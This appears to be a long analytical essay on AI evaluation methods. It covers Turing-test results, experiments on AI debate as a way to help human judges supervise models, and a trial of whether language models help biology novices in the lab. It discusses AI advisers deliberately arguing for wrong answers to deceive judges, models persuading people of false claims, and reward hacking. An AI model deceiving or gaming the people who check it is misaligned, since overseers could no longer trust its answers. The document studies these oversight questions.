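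The result also depends on whether judges can question the witnesses. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave transcripts of earlier games to new judges, who could not ask questions. These judges did worse than the live interrogators, and they rated the best GPT-4 witness as human more often than they did real people. People often read conversations without joining in, so live tests may underestimate how often machines pass as human in everyday life.

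### Does a pass show intelligence?

Turing argued that if we cannot tell a machine's conversation from a person's, we have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. An old objection is that people too readily see a mind in simple programs. ELIZA's 23% gives this some support, and GPT-4o's 22% gives it more, because a test that scores those two systems about equally is not ranking them by intelligence. Jones and Bergen answer that many interrogators who chose ELIZA did so because they found it sarcastic or rude and thought an AI wouldn't be. This makes the interrogators look less gullible, but it also confirms that they were judging whether the witness fitted their idea of an AI.

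Another objection is that the persona wins by superficial tricks such as slang and bad spelling. Interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and most often justified their verdicts by the witness's style of language. Some of their most accurate verdicts came from noticing that a witness did not know something. Jones and Bergen argue that tricks cannot be the whole explanation, because in a three-party game the machine has to seem more human than a real person does. But if interrogators decide mainly by style, a machine with better-chosen style can win that comparison too. The human witnesses had no coaching, and Jones and Bergen concede that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if told to play the same character.

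People also wrote the persona. In UC San Diego's account, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do so. The defence is that every AI system needs some instructions, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. This supports the claim that the system passes more than the claim that passing shows intelligence, since working out how to seem human is arguably the part of the task that requires the most intelligence.

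Some philosophers reject any behavioural test of intelligence because they think intelligence depends on what happens inside a system or on its connection to the world. They would object whatever the win rate. Jones and Bergen do not try to answer this objection. They treat the test as one piece of evidence among many, mainly about humanlikeness. They also see an advantage over fixed benchmarks, because an interrogator can follow up on a weak answer.

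There is some evidence that a different imitation task can track ability. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) had language models imitate one another, with 50 to 80 trials per pair. The scores separated stronger from weaker models much as ordinary benchmarks do. In this version, a model has to reproduce the behaviour of a particular system, so a single persona designed to sound like a careless teenager would help little.

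## Debate as a help to human judges: null results followed by positive ones

Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI in which a judge hears two AI systems argue for different answers and decides which answer is true. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 for systems that know more than the people checking them. Developers train models partly on human ratings, and a rater who can't tell a true answer from a plausible false one will reward both. In a debate, each system has an equally capable opponent with a reason to expose its errors. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a system trained to win debates should learn to tell the truth.

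The first experiments with human judges found no benefit from debate. Later experiments found one, but they also changed what the judge could read and the baseline debate was compared against.

### Two null results on reading questions

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used people instead of AI systems as debaters. They took questions from QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Fourteen hired writers read the stories and argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, supporting each argument with one to three quotations. Then 194 crowd workers judged which answer was right, with 90 seconds to look at the story and any other material they had.

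The workers rotated through three conditions. With the story alone, they were right 62.5% to 70.2% of the time, depending on how the team had picked the wrong answer. Adding the quotations raised this to 72.3% to 74.0%, and adding the arguments as well lowered it to 67.7% to 71.7%. The quotations therefore helped, but the arguments made no difference or slightly reduced accuracy.

The paper gives no confidence interval for the effect of the arguments, but the released data allow a rough estimate. They cover 1,472 questions, with three judgments per question in each condition. Averaged over the question types, the arguments lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points. The margin of error is about 2 points if all the judgments were independent, and a little over 3 if the three judgments on a question always agreed. This version of debate is therefore unlikely to raise accuracy by much more than 1 point,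 which is a far more precise result than most failures to show a gain.

The conclusion depended on which baseline the team used. Quotations and arguments together improved accuracy by about 2 to 4 points over the story alone, and the team could have reported that as a success for debate. Instead, it compared the combination with the quotations alone, which isolated the effect of the arguments.

Parrish and colleagues wrote that the result was not strong evidence against debate in general. They suspected that the arguments had failed because neither side answered the other, and tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). New writers added a rebuttal to each argument. The team kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot. Judges had up to five minutes per judgment, with the story and quotations available,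 and could abstain.

After the rebuttals, judges were right 72.2% of the time with arguments and 74.8% without. When the team paid them more to abstain if unsure, the figures were 64.7% and 66.7%. With abstentions excluded, none of these conditions had a significant effect on accuracy. Poor writing probably doesn't explain the lack of effect, because raters scored the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average and judged that at least 85% of the rebuttals answered the other side. But the paper gives no interval for the effect, so it is unclear how large a benefit the result rules out, and the result is best treated as inconclusive. The abstract goes further and concludes that debate is not a helpful format for reading comprehension questions.

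### Positive results when the judge could not read the story

Samuel Bowman and Vishakh Padmakumar, both members of the second team, also worked on the next study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). It again used QuALITY, but the judge never saw the story. The debaters, most of them from a university debating team, could read it and reveal short quotations that the software had checked. The judge could question both sides and chose when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round. On average, a debate lasted 2.7 rounds and revealed 3.5% of the story.

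The study compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser whom the researchers have randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 21 percentage points, so the evidence was fairly weak. The study was also not fully randomised, because the team had collected debates since February 2023 but added consultancy only in June, and the participants changed over those months. The difference remained just significant when the team adjusted for differences between judges.

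The same study tried GPT-4 as the debater and adviser, and found no advantage for debate. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. The interval for the difference runs from about −15 to 11 points, so the comparison is inconclusive. GPT-4 used fewer quotations than people did and often repeated them. It also lied unconvincingly, so judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

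Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, put more effort into the AI debaters. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 candidate arguments, and the software kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. The team ran seven trial experiments with human judges, changing the prompts, models and length limits, and then tested the final version on 47 new questions. Twenty-one judges gave 953 verdicts. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Judges with no help scored 60%, though on a separate batch of 24 questions.

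Treating all the verdicts as independent gives an interval of about 5 to 15 points for debate's 10-point lead over consultancy. The true interval is wider because the verdicts cover only 47 questions. However, the paper lists all seven trials, and debate beat consultancy in every trial that included both. The 10-point lead also falls within the wide interval from Michael and colleagues' AI debates, so the two studies don't conflict.

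| Experiment | Who argued | Rounds | What the judge could read | Debate compared with | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | Hired writers | 1 | Story for 90 seconds, quotations | Story and quotations, no arguments | 68–72% against 72–74% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Hired writers | 2 | Story for up to 5 minutes, quotations | Story and quotations, no arguments | 72% against 75% |
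| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Mostly student debaters | 2.7 on average | Quotations only | One adviser, wrong half the time | 84% against 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | GPT-4 | 3.8 on average | Quotations only | One adviser, wrong half the time | 78% against 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 3 | Quotations only | One adviser, wrong half the time | 88% against 78% |

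None of these papers describes a pre-registered plan. Khan and colleagues came closest to the full design because they kept the final questions separate from the trials, but they don't report fixing an analysis or decision rule beforehand.

### Which change made the difference?

Michael and colleagues name three changes that might explain why they succeeded where the earlier studies had failed. Their debates could continue until the judge was satisfied, the judge could ask questions, and the judge couldn't read the story.

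Later results make the first two explanations less likely. Khan and colleagues' judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. When models acted as judges, extra rounds did not help, and accuracy was highest after one or two. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also reports equal accuracy for one-turn and two-turn debates. The most likely of the three explanations is therefore that the story was hidden from the judges. A debater's account is more useful to a judge who can't search the text and must rely on the debaters for all information about it.

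The comparison had also changed, so even this explanation is uncertain. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments add anything to quotations, while Michael and colleagues tested whether two opponents are better than one adviser and had no group of judges who saw the quotations alone. Khan and colleagues did test quotations alone, using a model as judge. The model was much more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments, because free text gave the debater on the wrong side more room to mislead. This agrees with the 2022 finding. Much of the benefit of debate in these experiments may come from having two opponents choose the evidence, with the arguments adding little.

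An experiment would settle the matter if it varied only the judge's access to the story and kept the questions, debaters and comparison the same. None of these studies included such an experiment with human judges.

### Was a single adviser a strong baseline?

A judge who always believes the adviser in consultancy will be right exactly half the time, because the researchers make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. Real AI systems are often right much more than half the time, at least on questions that people can check. Let q be the share of cases in which the adviser argues for the right answer, R the judge's accuracy in those cases, and W the judge's accuracy in the others. Then

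judge's accuracy = q × R + (1 − q) × W

In Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, W was about 60% and overall accuracy was 74%, so R must have been about 88% if the two kinds of case were equally common. With those values, consultancy would match debate's 84% if the adviser were right about 86% of the time. This estimate is rough, because judges who knew that their adviser was usually right would trust it more, which would raise R and lower W.

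Michael and colleagues deliberately chose the 50% rate, which gives debate and consultancy the same starting odds and represents a worst case in which an AI system is willing to deceive the person checking it. Consultancy is a reasonable comparison for that purpose. It also resembles ordinary use, because a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out.

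The danger has also grown since GPT-4, which was poor at deception. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when the listener had little confidence in either. Khan and colleagues had already found that making advisers more persuasive lowered the accuracy of model judges, while making debaters more persuasive raised it. In consultancy, an adviser arguing for the wrong answer can leave out the passage that would expose the lie, whereas an opponent in a debate has every reason to quote it. Khan and colleagues traced 74% of the human judges' mistakes in consultancy to a failure to get such evidence out of the adviser.

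But consultancy is a weak baseline for the claim that debate is the best way to help a judge. A stronger baseline lets the judge hear both sides without having them answer each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* includes this baseline, called double consultancy.

| Method | Accuracy on easier questions | Accuracy on harder questions |
|---|---|---|
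| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Two advisers, one for each answer | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| One adviser | 73.5% | 56.7% |

Debate leads the single adviser by about 9 points on both easier and harder questions. It leads two separate advisers by 0.3 points on the easier questions and 3.7 on the harder ones. So most of the apparent benefit of debate comes from hearing both sides, and the exchange between them adds little. As with the probes and optimizers, a better baseline removed most of the advantage, but here the baseline already included the main idea of debate, which is to present both sides.

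### Experiments without hidden evidence

After finding that debate could help when it revealed hidden text, researchers asked whether it also helps a judge who can see all the relevant material but finds it hard to evaluate. This is closer to debate's original purpose, since a future system might reason better than its supervisors as well as have access to more information.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker models as judges on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was assigned a side at random. According to later papers' summaries of the results, debate did not consistently beat a harder baseline, a judge answering alone, unless the judge lacked access to some of the information.

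Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed the requirement to lie. One model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution. In the debate condition, a critic also commented and was free to agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and had no detectable effect in the other two.

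A single critique brought nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues derived this explanation from the same five pairings it explains, and they call it a hypothesis that needs more testing. It fits the reading experiments, because a debater who has read the story has a large advantage over a judge who hasn't.

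Results with human judges are less encouraging when the adviser is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had 192 people answer difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. The participants knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read its arguments for both answers, and then everyone could chat with it freely. Reading both arguments didn't improve accuracy overall, though it did on questions the model had answered wrongly. The arguments made people more willing to reject wrong answers, but a method must achieve this without making them doubt too many right ones.

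Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier positive result. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) had found that people chatting with an unreliable model did better than people alone or the model alone. In the reanalysis, participants who continued past one exchange on factual questions were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have done well by answering what they already knew and trusting the model on the rest. That strategy would stop helping once the model knew everything they did.

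*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), is the largest recent experiment with human judges. They recruited 507 people and tested five procedures on little-known scientific and technological topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and adviser. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Judges who read a debate improved significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%, while those who had a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

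These figures don't establish that debate beat the adviser, because finding one significant change and one non-significant change doesn't show that the two differ significantly. The percentages correspond to 53 correct answers out of 92 after debate and 39 out of 80 after consultancy, a 9-point difference with an interval from about −6 to 24. The debate group also started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. The interval for its final 57.6% includes 50%, the score from guessing. The experiment is good evidence that debate changed some wrong beliefs, but weaker evidence that it works better than consultancy or leaves judges reliably right. Carro and colleagues calculated beforehand how many participants they needed, but they describe no registered plan.

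Debate had mixed effects on model judges in the same study. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues found that debate didn't beat consultancy with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, and they note that this differs from the results of an earlier study of people with strong views on COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). Success with human judges therefore doesn't automatically carry over to AI judges, which developers would need to use debate on a large scale. There is some early evidence that debate with AI judges can work. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) was the first to show that training models through debate makes them less likely to exploit flaws in how they are scored.

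### How far a null result reaches

Parrish and colleagues tested whether written arguments help people who have the story and key quotations in front of them, and found no benefit. The later successes didn't refute that result, because no later study repeated the test with human judges and found a benefit. They did refute the broader claim that debate doesn't help people answer reading questions, since one convincing counterexample was enough to do so.

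The same limit applies to positive results. Khan and colleagues showed that debate helps people who can't read a text, when the debaters can quote from it and the alternative is an adviser who is wrong half the time. They acknowledge that without checked quotations, a debater on the wrong side could invent a different story. A report that debate had failed without such quotations would limit their result in the same way that theirs limited Parrish's.

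So a verdict should name the conditions it covers. The single-turn study supports the claim that arguments add no more than about a point to human accuracy when judges have 90 seconds with the story and the quotations. Saying that "debate doesn't help" omits all of those conditions. Researchers can't test every combination, so they have to generalise to some extent, but they should have a reason to think that the conditions they omit don't matter. Here the judge's access to the story probably mattered a great deal.

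### Misleading failures to replicate

A replication can fail because of its own design. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, argue that replicators, like original researchers, have an incentive to get a publishable result, which in psychology has often meant a failure to replicate. They can produce one by changing the setting so that the effect has little chance to appear, or by choosing an analysis that makes significance less likely, such as one with an unnecessarily strict threshold or too many control variables. Pre-registration doesn't prevent this, because a team can register those choices in advance and still appear rigorous.

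Their main example is their own dispute over voter turnout. In two experiments published in 2011, Bryan and others found that people voted more often after answering questions about "being a voter" than about "voting". They argued that the noun appeals to people's wish to be a certain kind of person. They ran the experiments on the day before and the morning of prominent elections. A replication with more than 14 times as many people found no effect, but it took place before primary elections. Nearly half of these were uncontested, and few people would take much pride in being a voter in an uncontested election.

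The replicators then ran a second study during more prominent elections and again reported no effect. This time they included people surveyed up to three days early and others surveyed late on election day, some of whom had probably already voted. Bryan and colleagues reanalysed the data for the day before the election, the closest match to the original experiments, and found the effect under many reasonable analyses.

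This shows that a large, careful-looking replication can miss an effect, but it is less convincing as proof that the wording works. Bryan and colleagues acknowledge that they were defending their own finding, and they chose the subset after the replicators had published. They had good reasons for the choice, since the original experiments had used the same timing, and their methods were designed to limit the influence of arbitrary decisions. Still, a new experiment restricted to that day would be a stronger test than a post hoc reanalysis.

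A simpler case in the same paper shows how a basic check can expose a failed set-up. In a study of charity appeals sent by post, 11.8% of recipients gave money, but in a replication that used mass email, fewer than 0.002% did. With almost nobody giving, no difference in wording could have had a visible effect.

### Excusing every failure

No two studies are identical, so supporters of any idea can always blame a failure on some difference in setting. Sceptics quoted by Bryan and colleagues regard such explanations as excuses from people who don't want to accept a result, and challenge them to run a new study that corrects the supposed flaw. That is a fair demand, because anyone who explains a failure is also predicting what will happen when the cause is removed.

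One such prediction about debate failed. After the first null result, Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate hadn't helped because it lacked rebuttals, but accuracy still didn't improve when they added them. The explanation based on hidden text has done better. It predicts that debate should help when only the debaters can read the source, and should help much less when the judge can read it too. The first part held in two studies, with both human and AI debaters. The second part fits the 2022 results and most of Kenton and colleagues', but the explanation was drawn from those same results.

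Elasky and colleagues' broader explanation, that debate helps when the critic knows something useful and the judge checks it, is more at risk of becoming an excuse, because after any failure a supporter could say that the critic must not have known enough. Measuring both conditions first avoids this. Elasky and colleagues propose comparing how well the critic and the judge each recognise wrong answers on their own before using debate, and testing whether the judge verifies what the critic says. A team could register the predicted result for each new pairing of models. If debate then failed where the team had predicted success, the explanation would be wrong.

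## Language models and laboratory novices: a null result with low power

Unlike the debate experiments, which tested whether AI can help people judge an answer, an uplift trial tests whether AI lets people do something they could not do without it. Governments and developers want such trials most for dangerous skills, where a null result is good news but a false null could do harm.

By early 2025, language models were outscoring specialists on written biology tests. It was unclear whether access to one would also help a beginner in a real laboratory, because earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a much larger trial in summer 2025. The results, published in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues), showed no significant difference in the main outcome between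 beginners with and without access to a model.

### The design and its amendments

The team recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks the participants worked alone, four hours a day, on five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The team chose low-risk materials and told participants the goal of each task but not how to reach it.

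The study randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The internet-only group had search engines and instructional videos, so it was a much harder baseline to beat than beginners with nothing. Before the assignment, everyone took the same four-hour course on using language models. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off, so blocked requests are unlikely to explain the result. Four people in the internet-only group admitted to occasional AI use, but excluding them changed no conclusion.

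An independent statistician assigned participants to groups using public random numbers from NIST, drawn at times the team had registered beforehand so that nobody could quietly repeat an unwelcome draw. Participants knew their group, but almost nobody else did. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed the groups together, and the people who assessed and analysed the samples did not know who had used AI.

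Hong and colleagues registered the trial before participants began and registered a full statistical plan later, while still blind. They also made several changes. On the second day they eased the requirement for moving on from the warm-up task because few participants were meeting it. They replaced the planned significance test with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. After the last session they cut the pass mark for one task to a fifth of the original because they had given participants too little material to reach it.

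The team was blinded when it made the late change to a pass mark, so it could not see which group would gain. In an unblinded study the change would be alarming, because a team could pick the mark at which its favoured group looked best. Blinding gave some of the protection that a fixed plan normally gives, and it allowed the team to correct a mistake it had not foreseen.

### What the trial found

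The primary outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four people in the AI group completed them (5.2%), against five in the internet group (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second and equals 1 when there is no difference, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with a success rate in the AI group anywhere from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to more than two and a half times that rate. The team had set no equivalence band, and under the three-verdict rule the result is inconclusive.

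| Outcome | Planned rates, internet and AI | Observed rates, internet and AI | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 18.8% and 40.4% | 6.6% and 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Cell culture (core) | 53% and 58% | 55% and 69% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 58.5% and 85.5% | 18% and 16% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production (core) | 42% and 63% | 12% and 18% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
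| Pipetting (warm-up) | Not given | 78% and 82% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| RNA measurement | Not given | 7% and 10% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1. Cell culture came closest to significance, with a one-sided p-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the p-value was 0.025. The AI group as a whole also succeeded about six days sooner.

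This is the trial's best evidence of a benefit, but it is fairly weak. The team tested four secondary outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons, and a Bonferroni correction would have required a p-value below 0.0125. Looking only at people who kept attending also loses some of the protection of random assignment, because having AI may affect who stays.

Hong and colleagues then broke four of the tasks into 22 steps and found the AI group ahead at 21 of them. But a person who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a few capable people can put their group ahead at every step. A model of how far each person got, which accounts for this, gave an 81% to 96% probability of some benefit, depending on the task.

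They also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the results were in. For a typical task of this kind, it estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and its starting assumptions are right. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79. The estimate was above 1 because the model also used results from tasks where more people succeeded. That is reasonable if AI helps about equally with every task, but the transcripts suggest it didn't, since participants got usable instructions for cell culture but often got wrong answers for molecular cloning.

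Active Site's summary gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 times for the uplift to an average novice, which matches the post hoc model. The registered comparison gives a wider range, 0.24 to 2.62, so someone who read only the summary would think the trial was much more precise than it was.

### Why the null is weak

The team had planned for 90% power. Based on pilot simulations, it assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, which required about 75 people in each group. The planned baseline for cell culture was almost exactly right, but the team had expected 58.5% and 42% of the internet group to succeed at the other two core tasks, and only 18% and 12% did. Because the outcome required success at all three tasks, both errors affected it.

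Hong and colleagues estimate that, with so few successes, the study had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and about 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio of 2 means twice as many successes per failure, which would raise the success rate from the 6.6% baseline to about 12.3%. The calculation takes only the baseline from the observed results, so it isn't circular.

The study's power was probably lower than the published 36%, which is close to what the originally planned test would have achieved. Fisher's exact test is more conservative with small counts, and a direct calculation gives it about 23% power for the same effect. Even with the original test, 80% power would have required about 315 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

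The AI group's completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, with an interval for the difference from −9.9 to 6.9. The planners had hoped to detect a gain of 21.6 points, and a gain of that size is very unlikely given this result. But their figures also imply a risk ratio of 2.15, which lies inside the trial's interval for that ratio. The trial is therefore good evidence against a gain of 20 points but poor evidence against a doubling of the completion rate. The abstract's conclusion that the models "did not substantially increase" completion holds only if "substantially" means by about 20 points.

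Hong and colleagues recommend larger pilots or longer trials. A cheaper safeguard would be a pre-registered rule to count successes partway through, with the groups pooled, and extend the trial if there are too few. This does not bias the comparison, because nobody sees the difference between the groups.

### How far a null should move the odds

A likelihood ratio makes the weakness of a null concrete. It compares how probable a result is if an effect of a given size exists with how probable it is if there is no effect. Multiplying the earlier odds that the effect is real by this ratio gives the new odds:

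after a null: (1 − power) / (1 − false-positive rate)

after a positive result: power / false-positive rate

The trial's one-sided test allowed a false-positive rate of 5%, and its published power was 36%. A null result therefore multiplies the odds of a real effect by 0.64 / 0.95, or about 0.67. Someone who previously thought a doubling of the odds of success was as likely as no effect should now put the probability of a doubling at 40%.

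| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Null, 36% power | 0.67 | 40% |
| Null, 73% power | 0.28 | 22% |
| Null, 90% power | 0.11 | 10% |
| Positive, 80% power | 16 | 94% |
| Null at 36% power, then positive at 80% | 10.8 | 92% |
| Null at 90% power, then positive at 80% | 1.7 | 63% |

A single good positive study would far outweigh a null result like this one, but it would leave the question fairly open if the null result had 90% power. The factor of 16 assumes that the positive study was the only attempt. If readers learned only that at least one of a team's five independent studies had succeeded, the factor would be about 4.4.

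The first two rows cover the Active Site trial, for odds ratios of 2 and 3. Its null result is weak evidence against the smaller benefit and stronger evidence against the larger one.

Calling the result "null" also leaves out which group did better. The AI group finished slightly behind, with four successes to the other group's five, and a real benefit would make that less likely than a small, non-significant lead. Given nine successes in all, this split is about 0.42 times as probable with an odds ratio of 2 as with no effect. If those two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the split lowers the probability of the benefit to about 30%.

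In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%, while virologists expected 30% and 40%.

Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the outcome. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. A small change seems right for evidence of this strength. They were bolder about a repeat with 2026 models, where the median forecast for the AI group was 7% and the middle half of forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. That range is narrow given that only nine people succeeded,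 and it leaves hardly any room for better models to make a difference.

### Did participants get the best out of the models?

Whether poor elicitation counts as a flaw depends on the question. Clumsy prompting is part of the answer to how much the models helped a typical beginner after a four-hour course, but it can produce a false negative if the question is how much they could help a determined person with months to learn.

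Some evidence suggests that participants used the models badly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could interpret images of a failing experiment. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less useful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

Hong and colleagues report that heavier users did not do significantly better at cell culture, and they take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success. This is another weak null, because the odds ratio for one standard deviation more use was 1.39, with a wide interval from 0.71 to 2.73. People who are stuck may also ask more questions, which would hide a benefit.

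Recruiting more participants can't make up for poor elicitation. Suppose there is an even chance that users got too little from the models for a real benefit to appear. A study with a nominal power of 90% then has an effective power of about 48%, halfway between 90% and the 5% false-positive rate, and a null result multiplies the odds of a real benefit by 0.55 instead of 0.11. With unlimited participants, the factor would still be 0.5. If there is serious doubt about elicitation, the money is better spent on training participants to use the models than on recruiting more of them.

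Sion's maze study suggests a positive control as a remedy. A trial could give its AI group short computer exercises that the models can solve alone. A null result in the main comparison would count only if participants first got most of the correct answers from the models. If they failed, the team would know within days that there was a problem with the participants' training.

### A computer-based study that found a large benefit

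In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested models of the same generation on work that needs only a computer. Across eight sets of biology problems, access to the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The abstract describes novices with access as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4.

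The design was looser than Active Site's. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 with scientific training and programming experience mostly did one task each in one condition. Results for six of the eight problem sets depend on the group of ten. The paper describes no registered plan. Still, the interval starts at 2.63, so these faults would have to bias the result a lot to account for the whole effect, and the AI users did better on seven of the eight sets.

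The study also found that the best model working alone outscored novices using models on most of the tests. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49% and novices using models scored 25%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, where assisted novices scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. But some participants had found questions from that test posted in full online, so leakage may explain part of the novices' lead.

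The AI group did better on every set except a long virology problem, where it scored 53% and the internet group scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key research paper, and they suspect that this removed the models' main advantage, which was finding it. In the debate experiments, too, help mattered most when people lacked the source. The explanation is tentative for the virology problem, because the team also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions.

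The two studies measured different things, so they do not contradict each other, but the laboratory trial limits how much of the benefit could have carried over. At the trial's 6.6% baseline, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean that about 23% of the AI group succeeded, well above the upper end of the interval. The trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

### The reanalysis of November 2026

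One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which text cannot teach. Another is that the models gave bad advice. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the research institute RAND tried to distinguish between these explanations by reading the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans focused on choosing the right components from a supplied list, a step of the cloning task that participants could do entirely on a computer.

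In the original coding, 56 of the 77 people passed this step, though many of them had requested several components, only some of which were right. Because only 12 went on to complete the task, it looked as if 44 people had chosen correctly and then failed at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues re-coded the step by what each person used in a final attempt. They found that 27 people had used a wrong combination, including the four already counted as failures, and that another four had paired the right components with the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, of whom 12 did.

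The success rate for the hands-on part therefore rises from 21% to as much as 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues present this as an upper limit, since the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. It is probably too high an estimate for everyone, because people who choose correctly are likely to be more careful in general. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written prompts much better.

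This is a specific, checkable reason why a second trial might turn out differently. The team that ran the first trial could only guess at such a reason. It doesn't change the first result, because the new counts cover only the AI group, and four people in one group and five in the other still completed the core tasks. The researchers also picked the step after the trial was over, partly because they expected models to be useful there. And better advice from a model may not lead to a better experiment, because a novice still has to ask the right question, believe the answer and carry it out.

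The reanalysis does, however, allow a prediction. If newer models led all 60 people who attempted the step to the right choice, and 41% of them then succeeded, about 32% of the AI group would complete the cloning task instead of 16%. If the internet group stayed at 18%, a trial of the same size would have only a little over 60% power to detect this optimistic gain. A new trial would need more people, or a primary outcome that more of them can reach.

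It would also need new items, because the reanalysis prints the correct choices for this step. Participants in either group could now look them up, and future models may learn them in training. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work.

### Using a null in a safety decision

A developer testing a model for dangerous abilities may hope for a null result, and a small trial with poorly trained users is the easiest way to get one. In most research, teams hope for a positive result, which a weak study makes harder to get, so the usual burden of proof should be reversed here. Before calling a model safe on this evidence, a developer should have to show that the upper end of the interval for the model's effect lies below a harmful margin set in advance.

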